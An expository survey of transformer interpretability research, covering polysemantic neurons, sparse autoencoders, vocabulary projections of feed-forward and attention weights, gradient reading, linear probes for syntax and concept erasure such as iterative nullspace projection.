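A year after Geva and colleagues found patterns for all 160 keys, Elhage and colleagues reported only limited success in finding interpretable neurons. The exception was a group of neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. These clusters resemble the shallow patterns that Geva and colleagues found in lower layers.

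Geva and colleagues counted a pattern if it occurred in at least three of 25 prefixes, and found an average of 3.6 patterns per key. Researchers in the circuits programme wanted instead to reverse-engineer networks, which is harder when a neuron responds to several unrelated patterns. They call such neurons polysemantic.

Elhage and colleagues also wanted to derive a neuron's behaviour from the weights. In a one-layer model without normalisation or biases, the score of neuron $u$ at position $i$ is

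$$k_u \cdot x_i = k_u \cdot e(w_i) + \sum_h \sum_j a_{ij}^h \; k_u \cdot W_{OV}^h\, e(w_j)$$

The first term measures how much the current token activates the neuron, and the others measure this for each token that a head attends to. One could use these terms to identify the words that activate a neuron without searching any text, whereas a list of strong prefixes doesn't explain why the neuron responds to them. But the formula is useful only once someone has found neurons worth explaining, and in deeper models it must also include the effects of earlier neurons.

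They suspected that the difficulty came from superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. In a comment added in February 2023, Chris Olah, a co-author of the paper, noted that another group had since found typical neurons to be polysemantic.

### Neurons compared with learned features

If neurons mix concepts, one remedy is to train a second network to separate them. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's output $y$ as a sum of features, with a penalty that keeps most of them at zero:

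$$y \approx \sum_u \mathrm{ReLU}(k'_u \cdot y + b_u)\, v'_u + b$$

This has the same form as a feed-forward layer, but with new keys and values and training that rewards sparsity. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) asked how much this additional training improves on the neurons the model already has. They also tested transcoders, which imitate the feed-forward layer directly by predicting its output from its input.

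In one test, a language model summarised the texts that activate a feature, then used the summary to predict whether the feature would be active on new texts. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, neurons scored 0.71 and sparse autoencoder features scored 0.78. Keeping only the ten strongest neurons for each token raised the neurons' score to 0.77. These differences were small compared with the variation within each method. The test also included a feed-forward layer with random weights, a comparison missing from the 2020 work. It scored 0.68, so most of the neurons' score doesn't depend on training.

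One member of the team also rated 50 features of each kind without knowing where they came from, using the ten texts that activated each one most:

| Kind of feature | Superficial | Conceptual | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Neurons, ten strongest per token | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

Neurons do about as well as sparse autoencoders here, mainly because both do badly. The rater could not interpret 36 of 50 neurons, whereas the students in 2020 had found a pattern for every neuron they examined. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one rater and one layer. The rater also applied a stricter standard, which required a clear pattern overall and not just in three texts.

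The methods also find different things. Only 5.7% of the neurons had a value vector that closely matched one of the transcoder's, while 41% had no similar counterpart. Ye and colleagues could not tell whether the transcoder had split neurons into simpler parts or produced features that the model doesn't use. Studying neurons avoids the second problem because neurons are part of the model.

### The return to single neurons in 2026

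Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) makes a much more ambitious case for neurons, arguing that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread the early evidence for superposition. Most current models compute a neuron's activation as the product of two numbers, so it can be strongly negative. The neuron then adds the opposite of its value vector. Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". In Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, an estimated 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

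By comparison, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models, and warns that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself". Each step naturally extends the one before, but someone who saw only the texts that most strongly activate the final neuron might call it polysemantic.

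The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests some of this more directly in a Qwen model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward layers, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero raised prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron, and another model could use these descriptions to tell texts that activate a neuron from random ones with 95% accuracy. This supports the earlier choice to study strong activations, although 7.8% of activations is still a far larger share than 25 prefixes out of 100 million.

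A small share of neurons can still be a large number. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. From the smallest to the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Someone who can describe each neuron may still be unable to follow a prediction that depends on hundreds of thousands of them. The reply also points out that Tigges and colleagues did not count one expert, which processes every token. With that expert included, the Qwen model kept about 18% of its active neurons.

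*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examines what a neuron adds rather than what activates it. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model adds "John" both for a question about password-cracking software (John the Ripper) and for one about the author of a Gospel (the Gospel of John), although it looks polysemantic when judged by its key. In the paper's sample, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

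"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" (2020) had already separated a neuron's key from its value, but its annotators labelled only the keys, and its test of the values measured only whether they predicted a single next word. Many neurons that fail both tests may still have a readable effect. For the same reason, the polysemantic neurons that discouraged the circuits researchers may have seemed harder to interpret than they were.

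Shone and Dunlap also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. This fits the modest effect of knowledge neurons in BERT and counts against the idea that one entry holds one fact. It is compatible with a memory in which many readable entries each supply part of the answer.

Such a memory would be hard to erase. In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

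## Reading updates and weights in terms of the vocabulary

The 2020 study of key-value memories projected value vectors onto the vocabulary, but checked only whether the top token came next in the text. A value vector that favours a group of related words, such as names of drinks, would usually fail that test. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (March 2022), Geva, Caciularu and colleagues looked at longer lists of tokens and treated each value vector as a change to the model's current prediction.

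Updates can be read in terms of the vocabulary because vocabulary projection is linear. An update's token scores add to those of the hidden state $x$, whether the update comes from a whole feed-forward layer or a single neuron.

### A sub-update as a set of multipliers

A sub-update is a neuron's value vector $v$ times its activation $m$. Let $e_w$ be the row of the unembedding matrix for token $w$. After the sub-update, the logit lens gives $w$ the probability

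$$p(w \mid x + m v) = \frac{\exp(e_w \cdot x)\,\exp(e_w \cdot m v)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the numerators over the whole vocabulary. The sub-update therefore multiplies each token's unnormalised probability by $\exp(e_w \cdot m v)$. The score in the exponent has two factors. The static score $e_w \cdot v$ depends only on the weights, while the coefficient $m$ depends on the text and is the same for all tokens.

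Suppose a value vector has static scores of 1 for "tea", 0.25 for "coffee" and −0.5 for "the", and the neuron's activation is 2:

| Token | Probability before | Score | Multiplier | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 10% | 2 | 7.4 | 40% |
| coffee | 60% | 0.5 | 1.6 | 54% |
| the | 30% | −1 | 0.37 | 6% |

Geva and colleagues write that a positive score increases a token's probability. This is only true before normalisation. In the example, "coffee" has a positive score but becomes less likely because "tea" gains more. The formula also leaves out layer normalisation, although Geva and colleagues checked that their findings hold when it is included.

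### Labelling the lists of tokens

They sampled ten value vectors per layer from two models, for a total of 160 from WikiLM, the 16-layer Wikipedia model of the 2020 study, and 120 from the smallest GPT-2. Graduate students looked at the 30 highest-scoring tokens of each vector and described any pattern shared by at least four tokens. One list in GPT-2 contained "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi", and another "kg", "percent", "yards" and "pounds". The table shows the share of tokens that fitted a pattern, with and without patterns that consist of punctuation or very common words such as "the".

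| Vectors | WikiLM, all patterns | WikiLM, without common words | GPT-2, all patterns | GPT-2, without common words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single value vectors | 55.1% | 55.1% | 37% | 36.7% |
| Whole-layer outputs | 39.4% | 19.7% | 46% | 11.8% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | – | 16% | – |

The last row is the control that the 2020 study lacked. People found patterns in about two fifths as many tokens for random vectors as for real value vectors. In WikiLM, the only patterns for random vectors were groups of names, which fill much of that model's vocabulary. In GPT-2, 4% of the random vectors' tokens fitted a pattern of meaning, compared with 24.9% for real value vectors. This is good evidence that training makes the tokens associated with a value vector more related. But there were only ten random vectors, and they matched the real ones only in mean and standard deviation. Vectors that also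 matched the correlations between entries might have produced more patterns.

Labelling one vector took 8.5 minutes on average. Geva and colleagues think the students missed many patterns because they saw rare words and word fragments without context, and because some patterns, such as a list of European villages near rivers, required specialist knowledge to recognize. But a long search for any four related words can also produce false patterns.

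The comparison with whole-layer outputs is less clear than Geva and colleagues suggest when they call those outputs uninterpretable. In GPT-2, the students matched more tokens for whole layers than for single vectors. When common words were excluded, they matched far more for single vectors. Sub-updates are therefore more useful for identifying topics, but a list headed by "the" and "of" may still correctly describe what the layer does.

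### Promotion and suppression

The 2020 study had suggested that feed-forward layers work partly as a veto on the leading candidate. The 2022 experiments pointed the other way. Geva and colleagues ran both models on 2,000 passages, this time with a 24-layer GPT-2, and examined two kinds of event. In a saturation event, a layer moves the model's eventual answer into first place, where it stays. In an elimination event, a layer makes the leading token fall in the ranking. For each event, they recorded the scores that the ten largest sub-updates gave to the token in question. These are the averages for GPT-2:

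| Event | Highest score | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token reaches first place for good | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| Token loses first place | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |

Tokens that lose first place have a mean score near zero. Geva and colleagues concluded that the sub-updates push other tokens above them rather than pushing them down directly. The evidence from WikiLM is less clear, since even its winning tokens had mean scores below 0.01, although their highest scores were larger in magnitude than their lowest (1.2 and −0.8). The lowest scores show that some large sub-updates oppose the eventual answer. This opposition to the leading token became strong in the last two or three layers.

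Later studies found much more suppression. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) examined the bottom of each token list as well as the top. It found that over 80% of the neurons that detect a particular token add a vector pointing away from that token, so they help to remove the current word while promoting possible next ones. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) amends the 2022 paper's title, arguing that late feed-forward layers both promote and suppress concepts. Its suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token is one of those they suppress. For example, a neuron that makes years less likely is active just before a year, which would make sense if these neurons correct overconfident predictions. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) suggests the same role for suppression neurons, among others. It also reports that they outnumber promoting neurons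 in the final layers, so promotion describes the middle of a model better than its end.

Some of the largest sub-updates hardly affect the prediction. Geva and colleagues grouped similar value vectors and found that 1.7% of those in GPT-2 and 1.1% of those in WikiLM accounted for the extreme scores. Some of these vectors are in the upper layers and promote very rare tokens. A score of 5 multiplies a token's unnormalised probability by 148, but a token that starts at one in ten million is still far too unlikely to become the top prediction. Such vectors may leave an already formed prediction unchanged.

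### Turning value vectors up

If a token list describes what a value vector does, increasing the neuron's activation should make the model produce more text related to those words. Geva and colleagues tested this on 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. In under five minutes, they picked ten value vectors whose lists contained words such as "safe" and "thank", then fixed the corresponding activations at 3 while GPT-2 generated text. They also tested two existing methods for reducing toxicity and ten vectors chosen by an automatic toxicity classifier.

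| Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 unchanged | 58.5% | 21.7 |
| Ten vectors picked by hand | 30.8% | 25.3 |
| Ten vectors picked by the classifier | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing | 37.2% | 23.9 |
| List of banned words | 46.9% | – |

Turning up the ten hand-picked vectors, about 0.01% of the total, reduced toxicity by 47% but raised perplexity by 17%. As a rough control, the vectors chosen by the classifier had the same coefficients but reduced toxicity by only 10%, so the effect depends on which vectors are turned up, not just on disturbing the model. This is stronger evidence than the labels because the word lists predicted how the model's behaviour would change.

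The second application was early exit, in which the model stopped at a layer if its largest sub-updates resembled those that had accompanied saturation in 10,000 earlier examples. This saved 20% of WikiLM's layers, and the early answer matched the full model's 94.1% of the time. Simple classifiers trained on the hidden states saved 18.8% at 94.4% accuracy. Sub-updates thus indicate when a prediction is final about as well as the whole hidden state does, but offer little practical advantage.

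### Attention weights as tables of token pairs

The same reading works for attention heads. What a head moves from position $j$ is $a_{ij} W_{OV} x_j$. If $x_j$ is still just the token's embedding $e(w_j)$, this adds the following score to token $w$:

$$a_{ij}\,\big(e_w \cdot W_{OV}\, e(w_j)\big)$$

The attention weight corresponds to the coefficient $m$. The static score, in brackets, is one entry of $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, the table of token pairs in the circuits view. If a head's entry for "France" and "Paris" is 4 and the head gives "France" half its attention, it multiplies the unnormalised probability of "Paris" by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

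Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, combined the two lines of work and proposed a vocabulary reading for every weight matrix in a transformer. Their argument starts from the fact that the vocabulary is larger than the hidden state, so there is normally a matrix $W_U^{+}$ that undoes the unembedding, with $W_U^{+} W_U = I$. Inserting this product changes nothing. For a feed-forward key $k$ it gives

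$$k \cdot x = k^\top W_U^{+}\, W_U\, x = \big((W_U^{+})^\top k\big) \cdot \big(W_U x\big)$$

On the right, both vectors have one entry per token, so one can describe the key by the tokens it responds to. Dar and colleagues replace $(W_U^{+})^\top$ with $W_U$ because people read only the top 50 or 100 tokens, which represent the whole vector poorly under the exact inverse. The replacement makes the token lists more useful, but the equality no longer holds exactly.

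GPT-2 uses one matrix for embedding and unembedding, so $W_U^\top = W_E$. With vectors as columns, the approximate tables then match the circuits view as follows:

| Weights | Reading by Dar and colleagues | Counterpart in the circuits view |
|---|---|---|
| Value and output | $W_U W_{OV} W_U^\top$ | Expanded output-value matrix, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ |
| Query and key | $W_U W_{QK} W_U^\top$ | Expanded query-key matrix, $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$ |
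| Feed-forward value | $W_U v$ | The neuron's direct effect on the logits |
| Feed-forward key | $W_U k$ | The current token's direct effect on the neuron |

The two attention tables are identical to those of Elhage and colleagues, but the claims about them differ. In a one-layer attention-only model, the tables exactly describe how tokens affect the logits and attention scores, apart from position and normalisation. Dar and colleagues apply them to every layer of GPT-2, where $x_j$ also contains the outputs of all earlier layers. This treats the hidden state as if it were still made of token embeddings, an assumption that needs testing.

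Dar and colleagues list the highest-scoring pairs in the query-key table, but Elhage and colleagues warn that scores for different query tokens aren't comparable. Adding 10 to all of one query token's scores would move its pairs to the top of the list, but the attention weights after the softmax would stay the same.

Dar and colleagues also split each head into "subheads", pairs of one value column and one output row, which resemble a neuron's key and value. The rotation argument of Cordonnier and colleagues applies here too. Rotating a head's value vectors and undoing the rotation in its output matrix changes every subhead but not what the head does. A readable subhead may therefore reflect a rotation that training happened to favour, whereas the product $W_{OV}$ is the same for every rotation.

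Much of the evidence for the readings consists of examples. Dar and colleagues hand-picked a few of the 384 heads in GPT-2 medium and found token pairs related by gender, geography or spelling. In about 5% of feed-forward neurons, the key and value shared at least 15 of their top 100 tokens. A more systematic test used 60 film reviews. The top tokens of the most active weight vectors overlapped more with those of the hidden state in the same place than with those of a randomly chosen state.

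The best evidence comes from comparing separately trained models. Dar and colleagues correlated the weights of two BERT models that differed only in their random starting points. When they compared the weights directly, layers in one model matched layers in the other at random, because each model had developed its own coordinates. When they first projected the weights to the vocabulary, each layer tended to match the layer at the same depth in the other model. The weights must therefore relate consistently to the vocabulary, though a person might still be unable to read that relation.

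Two other experiments had mixed results:

- They fine-tuned GPT-2 to judge film reviews and projected the changes in its weights. Words like "amazing" and "incompetence" appeared for the queries, keys, values and feed-forward keys, but not for the two sets of weights that write to the residual stream. Projection should suit those best. Perhaps they changed differently because the fine-tuned model outputs a verdict and not a word.
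- They used the shared vocabulary to connect the lower layers of one GPT-2 model to a film-review classifier built on another. Three of 11 attempts reached about 70% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

### Reading gradients

Training changes weights by subtracting a multiple of the gradient, so one can ask which words a single training step writes into a model. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, worked this out for feed-forward layers. For a matrix that computes $y_i = W x_i$ at each of $n$ token positions, the gradient of the loss is

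$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i\, x_i^\top, \qquad \delta_i = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y_i}$$

For a prompt of $n$ tokens, the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of $n$ outer products of errors $\delta_i$ and inputs $x_i$, the same sum that underlies the memory form of Irie and colleagues. Its rank is therefore at most $n$, so for a ten-token prompt one can read ten vectors instead of thousands of neurons. One can project the vectors that have the same dimension as a hidden state into the vocabulary. These are the inputs $x_i$ for the first feed-forward matrix and the errors $\delta_i$ for the second.

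At the top of the model the errors have a simple form. If the correct next token is $t$ and the model gives each token $w$ the probability $p_w$, then, leaving out normalisation, the gradient at the last hidden state is

$$\delta = -(1 - p_t)\, e_t + \sum_{w \neq t} p_w\, e_w$$

If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 5%, the vector for "Paris" appears in the gradient with a coefficient of −0.95. The projected gradient should therefore rank "Paris" near the bottom of the vocabulary, and subtracting the gradient adds "Paris" to the output. Residual connections carry this vector back to every earlier layer, where the gradient also includes other terms.

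Katz and colleagues call the result "imprint and shift". A training step adds the current hidden state to some neurons' keys and subtracts it from others, changing how strongly they respond to similar texts. It also shifts the values of the active neurons towards the target word. When they trained GPT-2 to continue "Obama grew up in" with "Paris", the gradient's bottom-ranked token was "Paris" in most layers, and related words such as "Macron" also appeared. Across 100 prompts in GPT-2 and Llama 2, the rank of the gradient matrix equalled the number of tokens in the prompt over 98.5% of the time, except in the last layer, where only the final position matters and the rank is one.

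They then edited facts without computing a gradient. They ran the prompt once, recorded the activations $m$ at its last token, and added $\eta\, e_t\, m^\top$ to one second feed-forward matrix, where $\eta$ sets the size of the edit. On 1,000 facts, this changed the answer to the original prompt about as reliably as methods such as ROME, but it did worse than ROME on paraphrases and at leaving other facts unchanged. This may be because, for a text with activations $m'$, the edited layer adds $\eta\,(m \cdot m')\, e_t$, which pushes the output towards "Paris" for any text that activates the same neurons. Katz and colleagues caution that such an edit may only shift the output without changing the knowledge stored in the model.

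Their theory covers one plain gradient step on one prompt. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient entry by entry, which changes its rank. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) instead studies ordinary training in a simplified model whose weights start at zero. After the first step, the output matrix holds a table of which tokens follow which, weighted by how common each token is. This is close to the statistics that Elhage and colleagues expected in the direct path from embedding to unembedding.

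### Inferring what heads do

Elhage and colleagues note that a head's full table of token pairs is too large to understand by reading, and that some entries require outside knowledge. One entry makes "nes" more likely after "Israel" and "K", which makes sense only to someone who knows that Israel's parliament is the Knesset. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) instead tested each head for chosen relations. For country and capital, they counted how often the capital was among the top 10 tokens in its country's row of $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, or the top 25 in Llama models. They counted a head as performing the relation if this held for at least 15% of the pairs, a threshold they chose partly by comparison with heads that had random weights.

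They scored every head in six models for 20 relations and checked the scores by running the models. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the scores correlated with the heads' actual outputs at 0.44 to 0.95, with 0.85 for capitals. Context sometimes changed what a head did. For the relation between a word and its last letter, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36 when the head could attend to the rest of the prompt.

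The clearest result came from removing the heads that scored highest for capitals, which lowered Pythia 12B's accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero without hurting its performance on other relations. Removing the same number of random heads left accuracy on capitals at 95%. For turning adjectives into comparatives, removing the highest-scoring heads lowered accuracy from 91% to 20%, but it also lowered accuracy on other tasks from 92% to 63%. The weights can therefore be used to predict which heads a task needs, though other tasks also use some of those heads.

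To find relations that nobody had listed in advance, Elhelo and Geva took the 30 tokens whose embeddings each head stretches most and asked GPT-4o to describe what the head maps them to. GPT-4o found a pattern in 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, including one head that maps "day" to "month" and "month" to "year". In 80% of the cases that people checked, they agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern.

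An alternative is to split $W_{OV}$ into its singular vectors, which, unlike subheads, don't depend on an arbitrary rotation. Each term of the split has one direction that the head responds to and one that it outputs. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies this to CLIP, a model of images and text, and finds heads whose strongest terms concern colours, places or letters. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, used singular vectors to explain which words influence others. They put 800 words into 150 questions and measured how much each word changed the answers. Words that changed the answers more, such as famous names, also had larger components along the directions that $W_{OV}$ amplifies. This fits Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that rarer words have longer transformed vectors in BERT. However, Cho and colleagues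 still needed texts that activate the singular vectors to name them.

### Splitting a neuron's weights

Neurons are harder to describe from a token list when they mix several concepts. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, tried to separate the concepts without running the model. They used kurtosis, which is high when a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest lie close to the average. Neurons already known to represent a single concept tend to have high kurtosis. Starting from a neuron's weight vector $w$, they search for a nearby vector $v$ of the same length with higher kurtosis, by minimising

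$$-\lambda \log\big(1 + \mathrm{Kurt}(W_U v)\big) + 1 - \cos(w, v)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. They then hide the tokens that stood out and repeat the search, 50 times in all. They call the resulting vectors vocabulary channels. The method's name, ROTATE, suggests a tight constraint, but a rotation or reflection can turn $w$ into any vector of the same length. Only the cosine term ties a channel to the neuron.

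Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model write texts that matched a channel's description and texts that didn't, then checked whether the matching texts activated the neuron more. In two layers of Llama 3.1, 71% and 58% of channels passed, compared with at most 49% for features from sparse autoencoders and 25% for random channels. In Gemma 2, 46% and 47% of channels passed. When a language model described a neuron's output vector, removing a channel from the vector reduced that channel's words in the description by 87% to 90%, while removing a different channel made them slightly more common.

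A simpler method, which repeatedly takes the top tokens of the original list and hides them, did no better than chance in Gemma. This suggests that reading further down a mixed neuron's token list doesn't recover its other concepts, which is a serious problem for the earlier practice of reading these lists directly. The new method finds channels from the weights alone, but the descriptions in these tests also drew on texts that activate each channel.

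### Early layers and missing words

A list without a pattern can come from a vector with no clear function, or from one whose function the vocabulary can't express. These two cases are hard to tell apart in early layers. GPT-4o found patterns in 60% to 96% of heads in the middle and upper layers, but only 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. Katz and colleagues also found gradients harder to read in early layers. One could first translate the vectors into the last layer's coordinates, as the tuned lens does for hidden states, but that requires training.

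Geva and colleagues found patterns in every layer of GPT-2, so early layers can sometimes be read. But these patterns are ambiguous because GPT-2 uses the same embedding matrix for input and output. If an early value vector gives "dog" a high score, it may be predicting "dog" as the next word or recording that "dog" has just appeared in the text, and the score would be the same in both cases.

Other functions have no matching word at any depth. Elhelo and Geva expect their method to miss heads that deal with idioms or with a token's position, because no pair of single tokens expresses what these heads do. Names that take several tokens are less of a problem on the input side. In 53 of 64 combinations of model and relation, scores based on single-token names predicted the heads' behaviour on longer names about as well as on single-token names, or better, though the outputs in that test were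 still single tokens.

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe its weight changes in sentences rather than token lists. They train it on artificial changes with known effects, so they can check each description against a correct answer. In two trial settings, the models accurately reported hidden behaviours and summarised what they had learned from fine-tuning. For a change made by someone else, no such answer is available, and one would have to test the description against the model's behaviour.

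## Concepts as linear directions

A token list describes a vector by the words whose scores it raises most. But many concepts, such as gender or tense, are contrasts that recur across many pairs of words, and no single word stands for them. If a model represents such a contrast linearly, the two words in each pair should differ along the same direction. The transformer architecture doesn't guarantee that concepts are linear in this sense, and researchers were testing the idea on word vectors before the transformer existed.

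### Word arithmetic and word counts

In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues trained one vector per word and found regularities such as

$$\text{king} - \text{queen} \approx \text{man} - \text{woman}$$

One can then answer "man is to king as woman is to what?" by computing king − man + woman and finding the nearest word vector. How often this works depends on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, scored 75% on one set of analogies and under 30% on a larger one. Some correct answers are also weak evidence that the arithmetic works. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016) points out that "scream" and "screaming" probably have very similar vectors, so adding their difference to "debug" hardly moves it, and the nearest word may be "debugging" simply because that is the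 nearest neighbour of "debug".

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what these vectors contain. Mikolov's skip-gram method gives each word a vector $w$ and each neighbouring word a context vector $c$. Training raises $w \cdot c$ for pairs that occur together in the text and lowers it for $k$ random pairs per real one. With $n$ for counts, $N$ for the total number of pairs and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, one pair contributes

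$$n(w,c)\,\log \sigma(w \cdot c) + k\,\frac{n(w)\,n(c)}{N}\,\log \sigma(-w \cdot c)$$

to the quantity that training maximises. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w \cdot c = \log \frac{n(w,c)\,N}{n(w)\,n(c)} - \log k$$

The first term is the pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. Suppose that among a million pairs, one word occurs 1,000 times and the other 2,000 times. They would occur together about 2 times by chance. If they actually occur together 20 times, the first term is log 10, and with $k = 5$ the ideal dot product is log 10 − log 5 = log 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore factorises a huge table of co-occurrence statistics into two smaller matrices without building the table.

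The formula also suggests where the analogies come from. For two words and any context word, subtraction cancels everything except

$$(w_{\text{king}} - w_{\text{queen}}) \cdot c = \log \frac{P(c \mid \text{king})}{P(c \mid \text{queen})}$$

If the ratio of co-occurrence probabilities for "man" and "woman" equals the ratio for another gendered pair for every context word, the vector differences within the two pairs have equal dot products with each context vector, so the differences match. On this account, the gender direction reflects a regularity in the text.

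The derivation assumes vectors long enough to fit every entry of the table. Levy and Goldberg's experiments used 500-dimensional vectors for 189,533 words, and with $k = 5$ the trained vectors missed the best possible value of the objective by 36%. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to factorise a table, did at least as well as skip-gram on word similarity but worse on analogies. Levy and Goldberg suspect that skip-gram does better on analogies because it gives frequent pairs more weight. The factorisation explains which statistics the vectors approximate, but only partly explains why the vector arithmetic works.

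Elhage and colleagues cite this result for their simplest case, the transformer with no layers. In the same paper, Levy and Goldberg also showed that a related training method, noise-contrastive estimation, factorises a table of log conditional probabilities. This is an even closer parallel, because a transformer with no layers has to fit the same kind of table. Elhage and colleagues also call patterns like "keep … in mind" skip-trigrams, after Mikolov's skip-gram.

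### Probes for syntax

In a transformer, a word's vector depends on its context, so researchers replaced fixed offsets with linear probes. A probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a label, such as a part of speech, from a model's hidden states without changing the model's weights.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole syntax trees. They trained a matrix $B$ on parsed newspaper sentences so that

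$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \approx d_T(i, j)$$

where $d_T(i,j)$ is the number of steps between words $i$ and $j$ in the tree. Squared lengths suit this task. If each link in the tree has its own direction, at right angles to the others, then words two links apart differ by something like (1, 1), which has squared length 2. To score the probe, Hewitt and Manning connected the words of each test sentence by the shortest predicted distances and counted the correct links.

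| Vectors | Correct links |
|---|---|
| None (each word linked to the next) | 48.9% |
| Word vectors passed through an untrained LSTM | 59.8% |
| ELMo, an LSTM language model | 77.0% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The untrained network's low score shows that the probe doesn't learn to parse by itself. The relevant subspace is also small, though still much larger than a single direction. Projecting BERT-large's 1,024-dimensional vectors onto 64 or 128 dimensions worked as well as using all 1,024.

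Distance may not be the right description of this subspace. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) found that an ordinary parser of the same size recovered better trees than the probe in seven of nine languages. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) argues that distances don't show the type of a grammatical relation or which word depends on which. Hewitt and Manning had partly addressed the second problem with another probe, which predicts a word's depth in the tree and found the root of 89.4% of sentences in BERT-large. The distance probe is still used. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026), for example, uses one with 64 dimensions.

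### Projecting a concept out

If a concept lies along certain directions, deleting them should delete the concept. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, did this by training a linear classifier for the concept and projecting its direction $w$ out of every vector:

$$x \leftarrow x - \frac{w \cdot x}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

They then trained a new classifier on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no classifier did better than guessing. They called the method iterative nullspace projection.

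Ravfogel and colleagues' main test used GloVe vectors for 7,500 male-biased, 7,500 female-biased and 7,500 neutral words. At first a linear classifier told male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy, as expected, because they had chosen the words by their position along the "he" minus "she" direction. After 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%. Removing just ten learned directions lowered it to 54.4%, while removing the differences between ten hand-picked word pairs, such as "woman" and "man", lowered it only to 80.7%.

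They also applied the method to BERT's vectors for 393,423 short biographies, which a classifier used to predict each person's profession. The classifier's success rate differed between men and women, with a typical gap of 0.184 across professions. Removing gender with 300 classifiers reduced the gap to 0.095 but also lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%.

Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. That number may reflect their method more than the vectors. Suppose the average male word is at (1, 0.5) and the average female word is at (−1, −0.5). A classifier might use the direction (1, 0), and projecting that out leaves a difference of 1 in the second entry, so a second round is necessary. Projecting out the line through the two averages makes them equal in one round. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports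 that one projection of this kind hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the earlier method, and disturbs the rest of the space less.

The more serious limit is that a small neural network could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy after the 35 rounds, so a concept can remain in a non-linear form even when no linear classifier can detect it.

### Information the model does not use

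A successful probe shows that information is present in the hidden state, but the model may not use that information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this by removing a property from BERT-base's final hidden states and measuring whether BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before removal, BERT predicted words with 94% accuracy when the words were visible to it.

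| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
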